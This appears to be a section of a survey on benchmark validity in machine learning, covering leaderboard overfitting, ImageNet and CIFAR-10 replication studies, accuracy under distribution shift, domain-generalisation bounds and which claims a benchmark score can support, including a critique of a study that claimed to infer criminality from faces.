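Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants can learn from the leaderboard. The organisers choose a step, such as one percentage point. If a submission's error is lower than the contestant's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. Since an error rate can't fall below zero, a one-point step means a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times they submit.

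Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score on the leaderboard then grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, but halving the guaranteed error takes roughly eight times as many examples instead of four. The guarantee is also loose, allowing an error of about 22 points at 95% confidence for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels. A practical version of the Ladder sets the step from the standard error of the paired difference between two submissions. In their simulation of the attack, this version did far better than the guarantee, and its bias was no larger than the luckiest of the random lists would produce by chance.

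*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still overfit severely when the test set is small.

### Does repeated use spoil real benchmarks?

Contestants in real competitions submit serious attempts, not random lists. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, scores every submission on one part of the test data for the public leaderboard. It decides the final ranking by scores on another part, which it hides from contestants. If contestants overfit the public part, their public scores should be better than their final ones.

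*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that the two scores generally rise and fall together, although both vary considerably and a few competitions show large gaps between them.

Kaggle contestants have a reason to avoid overfitting to the public score, because prizes depend on the private score. Academic benchmarks usually have no private part, so researchers have less reason to avoid it. The public and private parts of a Kaggle test set also normally come from the same collection, so similar scores on both don't show how well a classifier would do on data from elsewhere.

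Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason overfitting is rare is that researchers in effect follow the Ladder when they pay attention to a new result only if it clearly beats the previous best. Another possible reason is that competing classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room to pick one that happens to suit the test set. Blum and Hardt found such shared mistakes in a Kaggle competition on photo quality with 1,785 valid submissions. They also compared the top ten submissions on the private data and found that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader. In that competition, sampling error made it harder to rank the leaders than overfitting did.

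### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories, for almost a decade. If the tuning had suited the classifiers to particular test images, fresh images should expose it. Recht and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10's test set as well as ImageNet's. They took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the original benchmark, and two of the researchers took the place of the student labellers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, compared with the 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the individual results:

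| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

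The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the original ones, and the newer classifiers' lead over older ones was larger on the new images. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 percentage points on the original ImageNet test set and by 28.2 on the new one. Across all the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

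Recht and colleagues concluded from this pattern that tuning explains little of the drop. Later classifiers had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, their advantage over earlier ones should have shrunk on fresh images. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't rule out overfitting that inflated every classifier's score equally.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also describes three versions of its new test set, drawn from one pool of photographs, that differed in how readily human workers had recognised the object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match it, 3.2 points lower on a clearer version and 2.1 points higher on the clearest. All three had correct labels, so the choice of correctly labelled pictures can change average accuracy by about 14 points. In each version, plotting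 the classifiers' new scores against their original scores still gave nearly a straight line.

### Why the matched images were harder

Recht and colleagues measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it as showing the object in question, and chose new photographs with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this procedure favours harder photographs, because each frequency was a noisy measurement based on only about ten workers' votes.

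Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear photograph and 50% would select an unclear one. In the old test set, 80% of the photographs are clear, because its makers had thrown out doubtful ones. In the pool of new photographs, only 30% are clear. Ten workers judge each photograph, and the researchers match old photographs that got eight votes with new ones that got eight votes.

A clear photograph has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight votes, and an unclear one has a 4.4% chance. The share of clear photographs among those with eight votes is then

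> old test set: 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) = 95%
>
> new pool: 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.044) = 65%

The old and new photographs have equal votes, but many more of the new ones are unclear photographs that received that many votes by chance. If the researchers match photographs in this way at every number of votes, 69% of the new test set will be clear, compared with 80% of the old one. A classifier that is right on 90% of clear photographs and 40% of unclear ones would score 80% on the old set and about 75% on the new one. The researchers could not detect the problem from their original votes, because they had chosen the new photographs to match on those votes.

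Engstrom and colleagues therefore had 40 new workers judge each photograph. These workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured averages of 71% and 73%. The overall rise probably reflects stricter rules about who could take part. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching using Recht and colleagues' votes, with five workers per image. With these noisier votes, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if their explanation is correct.

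They then estimated how classifiers would have done if the new images had been as easy to recognise as the old ones. Weighting the new images by the 40 workers' votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The votes are still slightly noisy, and a general-purpose correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The 3.6 depends on the choice of model, but weighting by votes alone accounts for about half the drop.

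The classifiers' error rate was still 11.7 points higher on the new images, but the correction changes the explanation, because most of the extra mistakes were associated with photographs that people also found less clear. The correction also removes the extra gain that newer classifiers had shown on the new images. A gain of one point on the old ImageNet set now goes with a gain of 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one. Gains therefore still carried over in full, which supports the ranking, but a slope near 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than a slope clearly above 1. Engstrom and colleagues note that overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points.

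### Accuracy on the line

Whether newer classifiers lost less performance on the new CIFAR-10 images depends on the measure used. The best classifier's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points and cuda-convnet's fell by 11. But the best classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's nearly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

A probit scale avoids the choice between these two comparisons. It converts each accuracy to the point on the horizontal axis of the standard bell curve where that share of the area under the curve lies to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, both CIFAR-10 classifiers fell by 0.45.

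Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why accuracies might line up on this scale. Give each classifier a skill, s, and each image a difficulty. The classifier is right if its skill exceeds the difficulty plus some random noise that follows a standard bell curve. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then difficulty plus noise has mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

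> accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))
>
> probit of accuracy = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

The probit of accuracy is a straight-line function of skill on any such test set. If every classifier keeps the same skill on a second test set with different difficulties, then a plot of the classifiers' probits on one set against their probits on the other must also be a straight line. Recht and colleagues stress that this model is an illustration and not the true explanation. Its main assumption is that one number describes a classifier's skill on both test sets.

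*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for such lines in tests of more than 3,000 classifiers, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. The last column gives R², which is 1 if a line predicts every classifier's result exactly and 0 if it predicts no better than the average result.

| Source | Target | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
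| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most lines lay well below the line where target accuracy equals source accuracy, so accuracy fell by a large but predictable amount. Training on more data from the source, training for longer and changing a network's settings moved classifiers only along the line. Pretraining (training a network on another dataset first) sometimes moved them to a different line, as with the wildlife cameras. An earlier study had found similar lines between ImageNet and several other test sets, including ObjectNet.

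In some of Miller and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data did not have a clear linear relation. They trained networks to find breast cancer in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, but they had no general way to predict which shifts would produce a linear relation.

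The top classifiers can also change order on new data even when R² is high. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, and a line can fit very well over such a wide range even if close competitors swap ranks. NASNet-Large was 0.4 points behind PNASNet on the old images and level with it on the new ones. Benchmark rankings are therefore much better evidence about classifiers ten points apart than about the top two.

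### When a higher score predicts a worse result

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced lines that slope downwards, meaning that networks with higher accuracy on the source test set had lower accuracy on the target. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the classifier must decide whether a digit is below five, and the digit's colour gives a partly reliable hint. Colour was a weaker guide in the target test set than in the source. They gave some training images the wrong label and trained the networks until the networks fitted every training label. The lines sloped upwards when few labels were wrong and downwards when many were.

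Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using the region of the world as the misleading hint. Without label noise, accuracy on source and target rose together, so the misleading hint alone did not reverse the relation. With a severe noise rate of 0.5, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions when networks fitted the noisy labels perfectly. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise, the two rose together again, though less closely than with clean labels.

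To fit a wrong label, a network has to use whatever distinguishes that example from the others, which usually has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and that in data from the source these features vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the relevant features contribute 0.5 in favour of the correct answer, the noise outweighs them less than 1% of the time.

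Now suppose every irrelevant feature is 0.5 lower in the target. The total falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, which outweighs the genuine evidence for almost every positive case, so the network labels nearly everything negative. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, its accuracy drops from over 99% to about 50%. The example requires the shift to run against the weights, as does Sanyal and colleagues' theorem.

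More training data can make this worse. If the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the classifier to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with label noise, adding training data raised accuracy on the source data but lowered it on the target data.

We can't tell from their results how often this happens outside their experiments, because they chose the noise and the hints. But the conditions for it are common. Labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports contain mistakes, and modern networks can memorise those mistakes.

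### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

If classifiers often rely on shortcuts, a higher score on the original source should predict a worse result elsewhere more often than it does. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to make classifiers work on unfamiliar sources. Across seven collections of datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods. One could conclude that shortcuts are rarely a serious problem.

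In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many benchmarks don't include the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful, so a classifier doesn't score higher on them by avoiding it.

In the earlier example of the mark on the scan and the shadow on the lung, a classifier that follows the mark is 95% accurate in hospital A, and one that follows the shadow is 80% accurate. If the external test uses a hospital C, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients, the classifier that follows the mark scores 90%. The other stays at 80%, so the ranking carries over. In hospital B, where the mark agrees for only 50%, the ranking reverses. Hospital C is a genuine external test, but a test can reveal the shortcut only if the mark agrees with the diagnosis for less than 80% of its patients.

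A version of Colored MNIST does include a harmful shift, because colour usually indicates the correct label in two groups of images but the wrong label in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups and did poorly on the third. Adding a fourth group in which colour also usually indicated the wrong label brought accuracy on the worst group much closer to the median. The same methods can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which sources the tester includes.

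A benchmark's average can also hide a harmful shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched several widely used test sets and found groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. The table uses invented figures to show how an average can hide such a group when 20% of the target images contradict a shortcut.

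| Classifier | Source | Ordinary target images (80%) | Images that contradict the shortcut (20%) | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B | 85% | 77% | 42% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 84% | 34% | 74% |

The values in the last column rise at every step. However, although C is the best choice for the target as a whole, it is the worst choice for one case in five.

A search through enough groups of images will find some where the line fails by chance, so finding such groups proves little by itself. A recognisable feature shared by the images in a group is better evidence. A stronger test would be to check whether the line also fails on the same groups for classifiers that were not used in the search.

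Neither study establishes how often shortcuts reverse in real target data. A benchmark that shows an upward line fairly represents what buyers will experience if hospitals like C are typical, but it misleads them if hospitals like B are common. The breast cancer networks and the chest X-ray networks that fell below chance in other hospitals are reasons not to assume that shifts like hospital B's are rare in medicine.

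### Rankings on very different data

While Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset, ImageNot, to be very different from it. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot, each of which had improved on earlier ImageNet results. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the algorithms' ranking was stable and their gains over one another were similar.

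The classifiers were retrained on the new data, so the result is about methods of building classifiers, not finished classifiers. It supports a developer's decision to pick a network design for its ImageNet score and then train it on photographs of factory parts, but not a buyer's decision to use a classifier trained on one company's parts for another company's parts.

*LOVM* (2023) studied trained models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions, and so need no retraining for new categories. The models' ranking varied between datasets, and ImageNet scores alone were not enough to choose between them because they missed these changes.

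Results from 2026 on whether rankings hold on new data are still scattered. Fomin's four classifiers for malicious prompts scored almost the same in cross-validation but very differently on datasets left out of training. When every classifier scores close to perfect, the benchmark barely separates them, so it provides little ranking that could hold on new data.

A ranking on apparently new data may also be less informative for models trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers designed many tests of unfamiliar styles, such as drawings, for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. Web-scale collections cover a wide range of styles, so a model trained on one may have seen many drawings already. A high score on drawings would then be closer to a score on data like the training set than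 to evidence about unfamiliar data.

### What theory can guarantee

A line fitted to past classifiers is an observed regularity and can fail without warning. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any source and target. Take a set H of possible classifiers, such as all the settings of one neural network. For any classifier h in H,

> target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ

The term d measures how different the source and target inputs are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair. (Ben-David and colleagues define their distance as twice this figure and then halve it in the bound.) The term λ, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in H can achieve.

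The proof compares h with g, the classifier whose source and target errors have the smallest sum, λ. If h is wrong on a target case, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus d plus λ.

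A tester can estimate the source error from labelled source examples. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs from the source and the target, because d depends on whether classifiers disagree, not on which one is right. But λ includes an error rate on the target, so a tester can't calculate it without target labels.

Suppose two hospitals take the same kinds of scan, so d is zero, and a classifier has a source error of 5%. If both hospitals define disease the same way, λ could be zero, which would limit the target error to 5%. But the second hospital may count a borderline finding as disease when the first counts it as healthy. If 15% of scans show that finding, every classifier must be wrong about each of those scans at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 15% and the target error could be as high as 20%. Unlabelled scans can't distinguish these two cases because they look the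 same in both.

Some methods predict target accuracy from unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of neural networks make the same prediction. When the networks' target accuracy follows their source accuracy along a line, agreement on the target also tends to follow agreement on the source along a similar line. A tester can draw this second line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. This works only if agreement and accuracy continue to rise and fall together. If the second hospital has changed its definition of disease, the networks will agree as often as before but be wrong more often.

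The bound also does little to show which of two classifiers will do better on the target. If d + λ is 30% and the classifiers have source errors of 5% and 10%, the bound caps their target errors at 35% and 40%, so either could do better. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds allow a precise forecast only if source and target accuracy are nearly equal. The lines they fitted gave precise forecasts even when the two were far apart, but without a guarantee.

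*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound for a classifier trained on the source. The bound has one term for the difference between the inputs and another for the difference between the rules that connect inputs to labels. The second term has the same problem as λ, because estimating it requires labels from the target, and anyone with enough of those can measure the classifier's target error directly.

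## What claims can a narrow benchmark support?

A score of 92% on a benchmark of skin photographs shows that a company's classifier labelled 92% of those photographs correctly. The company may also want to claim that the classifier will do as well on next month's patients, that it beats a competitor's product, or that it can recognise skin cancer. Each of these claims depends on assumptions that the score does not support.

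### The assumptions between a score and a claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows a method for checking such assumptions from educational testing, where examiners have long had to justify treating an exam mark as a sign of ability. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, so one benchmark can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. The paper writes the argument as

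> M ∧ A → I

An inference from a benchmark depends on both the measured scores and added assumptions. Researchers first write down the conclusion they want to draw and the assumptions it needs. They then look for evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

A score of 92% on a test set supports the claim that a classifier will score about 92% on similar data only if the test set has enough examples, drawn independently from one source and not used to build the classifier. A claim about other collections also requires evidence that scores vary little between collections.

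To show that one classifier is better than another, a test set must contain enough examples on which the two disagree. The claim can still hold if their scores change on new data, and rankings often stay the same even when every score falls.

A benchmark can support the claim that a classifier has an ability only if its task captures the essentials of that ability, its examples cover what each category means, and its metric rewards good performance. ImageNet falls somewhat short on all three. Each picture has a single label, although about 20% have several plausible ones. To compensate, the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the classifier's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a classifier that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish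 terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

How precise a test has to be also depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used a 15-year survey of American families to predict six outcomes, such as a teenager's school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. The test was precise enough to show that every method did poorly, even though it could not identify the best one.

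The data do not support the stronger conclusion, which some people drew, that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, so the methods may have had too little data to learn from. Follow-up interviews also found causes that the survey had not recorded. One girl's grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

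### Benchmarks presented as general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticise researchers for treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks.

GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. Raji and colleagues count half of the selected tasks as inference tasks, and call such collections "samples of convenience". Microsoft nevertheless called it a milestone toward general AI when its DeBERTa model overtook the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021. ImageNet's pictures were also unevenly chosen, with 45% from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

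An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can support a claim about all voters, because the pollster can say who the voters are and draw from them. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as understanding language, so benchmark makers can't draw tasks from it at random or say how much of it their tasks cover.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and want them to test concrete, well-defined tasks. They cite the shared tests in speech recognition and machine translation that began in the 1980s with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Because researchers all used the same data and scoring, they could compare methods fairly and track small improvements.

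A narrow benchmark can still rank the leading systems if their scores are far enough apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores were close together.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* is more hopeful about measuring general abilities. It argues that benchmarks can help if researchers also have a theory of the ability that predicts which observable behaviours go with it. But it concedes that such a theory would first need rigorous testing, and that researchers still don't know whether they can meaningfully compare language models' "cognition" with human cognition. For now, both papers therefore give similar advice about claims that a model "understands language".

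### Equal scores, different classifiers

Even within a narrow task, two classifiers may score equally well on a benchmark but behave very differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification. The training data allow many solutions that do equally well on held-out examples, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of an image network trained on ImageNet in the same way except for the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting parameters. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that graded eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

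Suppose that, in the earlier example, the scanner's mark and the shadow on the lung each agree with the diagnosis for 90% of patients in hospital A. One training run produces a classifier that follows the mark, and another produces one that follows the shadow. Both score 90%, and a larger test at the same hospital would only confirm that they score equally there. In hospital B, the shadow still agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients but the mark does not, so the classifier that follows the shadow scores 90% and the one that follows the mark scores 50%.

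The developer could get a warning from hospital A's images alone. If the mark and the shadow are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, the two classifiers disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of those images. Frequent disagreement between equally accurate classifiers suggests that they are using different cues. Agreement is less informative, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. To find out which classifier to keep, the developer needs images from elsewhere, or images in which the mark suggests the wrong diagnosis.

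Underspecification also makes a good external result from a single training run less reliable, because another model trained the same way might do worse. This may partly explain why two of the chest X-ray networks with nearly equal internal scores performed so differently on the Spanish images.

### Which test does each claim need?

| Claim | Test it needs | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
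| The classifier fails on a certain kind of input | Correctly labelled inputs of that kind, with other causes of error ruled out | How often such inputs occur |
| It works on this source | Enough independent random examples from the source, none of them used in development | All other sources |
| It works on new sources | Several sources that contributed nothing to training, with a score for each | Sources unlike those in the test |
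| It works for a subgroup | Enough examples from the subgroup, with their own score | Other subgroups |
| It works in use | A trial with the real users, threshold and mixture of cases | Other places and later changes |

A classifier can work well on average on new sources and still fail for a subgroup. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly language models' performance was spread across the topics within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. If 80% of a biology benchmark is about microbes and the rest is about plants, a model with 95% accuracy on microbes and 45% on plants will score 85%. Removing questions from over-represented topics often changed accuracy significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable.

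Grouping questions by how similarly a model responds to them can reveal weak spots that nobody thought to look for, but these groups may not match the ones a buyer cares about. A hospital that wants to use a classifier on patients over 85 still has to test it on enough of those patients.

For the last row, accuracy is only part of the evidence. The same accuracy may be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but that we might want 99% or more for deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The decision to use a classifier also depends on whether it treats subgroups fairly and on its side effects. For example, an accurate pneumonia alert does little good if it gives so many false alarms that doctors stop reading it.

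### Why refuting a general claim is easier than establishing it

One narrow test can refute a general claim. Suppose a vendor says that its classifier is at least 90% accurate in any hospital, but the classifier gets only 60 of 100 independent cases right at one hospital. A classifier with 90% accuracy would score that low less than once in a billion such tests, so the claim is false. If the classifier gets 95 cases right instead, the result is consistent with the claim, but the classifier could still be less than 90% accurate at another hospital.

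When each hospital counts as one example, a few successes support only a weak claim about hospitals in general. If ten randomly chosen hospitals all meet the 90% standard, we can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 26% of hospitals fall below it, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. By the rule of three, showing that no more than 1% fall below the standard takes about 300 hospitals without a failure. This assumes that the tester judges each hospital's result without error, so the real number is higher.

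A refutation also depends on assumptions. Wrong labels could explain a low score, and clutter in the images explained part of the drop on ObjectNet. The tester has to specify what failed. The open-source detectors did poorly on deepfake images from 2024, which refuted a claim about those trained detectors but not about what retrained ones could do.

### Can a network recognise a criminal?

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) claimed to have shown that software can infer criminality from a person's face. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no distinguishing facial hair, scars or tattoos. The 730 photographs of criminals came from the police, as Biometric Update's *Shanghai researchers create AI system detecting criminals from face features* reported. Wu and Zhang collected the other 1,126 from the web.

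Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a neural network, was 89.5% accurate, while labelling every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate. According to The Next Web (2016), they trained on 90% of the photographs and tested on the rest. Even if this accuracy came from a single test set of about 186 photographs, the Wilson interval would be 84% to 93%, so chance cannot explain it. When they repeated the experiment with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, which was further evidence that the classifiers had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

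However, each class came from its own source, the condition that creates the strongest shortcuts. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) argues that such confounding factors readily explain the high accuracies in this study and in a later one that reported 97%. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, also traced the problem to the training images and suggested that the network might have learned to detect smiles, because people tend to choose flattering pictures of themselves for the web.

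Wu and Zhang treated the consistent results of their four classifiers as evidence for their claim. But all four were trained on the same photographs, so they could all have used the same difference between the sources. The random-label experiment could not rule this out either, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the source as well as with the face.

Of the claims in the table, the study supports only the one that the network works on this source, here a particular pair of photograph collections. The study used no photographs from elsewhere and included no women. The results are also little guide to how well the network would work in practice. If 1% of men had a conviction, and the network correctly classified 89.5% of those men and 89.5% of the rest, only about 8% of the men it flagged would have a conviction.

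The labels are a further problem because they record convictions, which depend on whom the police investigate and what courts decide, as well as on what a person did. Wu and Zhang described their method as free of human observers' subjective biases, but the labels came from human decisions. Even high accuracy on new sources would therefore be evidence that the classifier can predict convictions, not that a criminal disposition is visible in the face.

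In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang wrote that they had intended their work only for academic discussion. They agreed that AI research needs policing for the good of society, but objected that some critics had misrepresented their motives. They also said that Chinese colleagues saw no smiles in the example pictures, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They conceded that they had not controlled for such faint differences in expression. A network could use a relaxed expression to classify faces just as well as a smile.

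A better test would take both groups' photographs from one source, such as identity-card pictures that the same offices took before anyone in the study had a conviction. If accuracy fell to chance, the original result must have come from the difference in sources. If it stayed high, researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as signs of poverty that also affect a man's chance of arrest. The 2016 data can support the much smaller claim that a network can tell about nine times out of ten whether one of these photographs came from the police or from the web.

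### A benchmark that states its limits

Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, are more careful about what claims their test can support. They collected 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware, such as memory modules and power supplies, to help recyclers recognise parts to reuse or resell. A network trained on these photographs correctly labelled 64.3% of 9,761 human-labelled test images.

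Lobandi and colleagues state that the test cannot measure accuracy on new websites, because only 4 of the 9,761 images come from a site with no labelled images in the training set. They report 60.3% accuracy on 355 images from the 22 sites with the fewest training images. If those images were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, but they resampled whole sites and got an interval from 40% to 73%. They treat the 60.3% accuracy as evidence that the network had not simply memorised particular sites, but they do not treat it as a test on new sites.

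Their abstract also reports an accuracy of only 42.1% on marketplace and auction photographs, which they consider the closest match to hardware leaving service, compared with 84.7% on pictures from a product catalogue. There were only 178 marketplace and auction photographs, so the margin of error is about 7 points, but the gap is far larger. None of the images came from the floor of a recycling facility, so the claim that the network works in use remains untested.

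The researchers also checked how much near-duplicates could inflate the score. About 37% of the test images had a near-duplicate that they had kept out of training. Adding those near-duplicates to the training set raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points against human labels, but by 3.0 points against an AI model's labels. The network had learned the AI model's label for each near-duplicate, right or wrong, and repeating that label counted as correct when the test used the model's labels. A benchmark with model-made labels therefore needs a stricter separation between training and test images.

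### Sampling in current benchmarks

Many benchmarks have weaker foundations. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The same review found that 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means choosing test items because they are easy to obtain. (The other 73% did not necessarily sample at random.)

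Convenience sampling can bias even a large test. Suppose a benchmark takes its arithmetic questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have chosen easy numbers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can multiply seven-digit numbers. The questions could still expose a failure, since a model that gets easy questions wrong can't do arithmetic reliably.

### What medical reporting rules require

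Medical researchers have checklists for reporting this kind of information. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, applies to studies that develop or test models for predicting a patient's diagnosis or future health. STARD-AI, from 2025, extends the older STARD checklist and applies to studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition.

| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD and STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How the researchers arrived at it, and why it was enough | The intended size and how the researchers determined it |
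| Source | Where the data came from and how representative they are | How the researchers collected, labelled and divided the data |
| Setting | The type of care, and the number and location of centres | Where and when the researchers found the patients, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or for convenience |

TRIPOD+AI also recommends that researchers describe differences between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it. STARD recommends reporting how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, and which other conditions the remaining patients had. With those details, a reader could recognise a study that compared only advanced cases with healthy volunteers.

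Neither checklist sets a minimum sample size or requires an external test, so a study can comply and still have a weak test. But full reporting lets readers judge which claims the test can support. Wu and Zhang disclosed where their two sets of photographs came from, and their critics used that information to challenge the conclusion.
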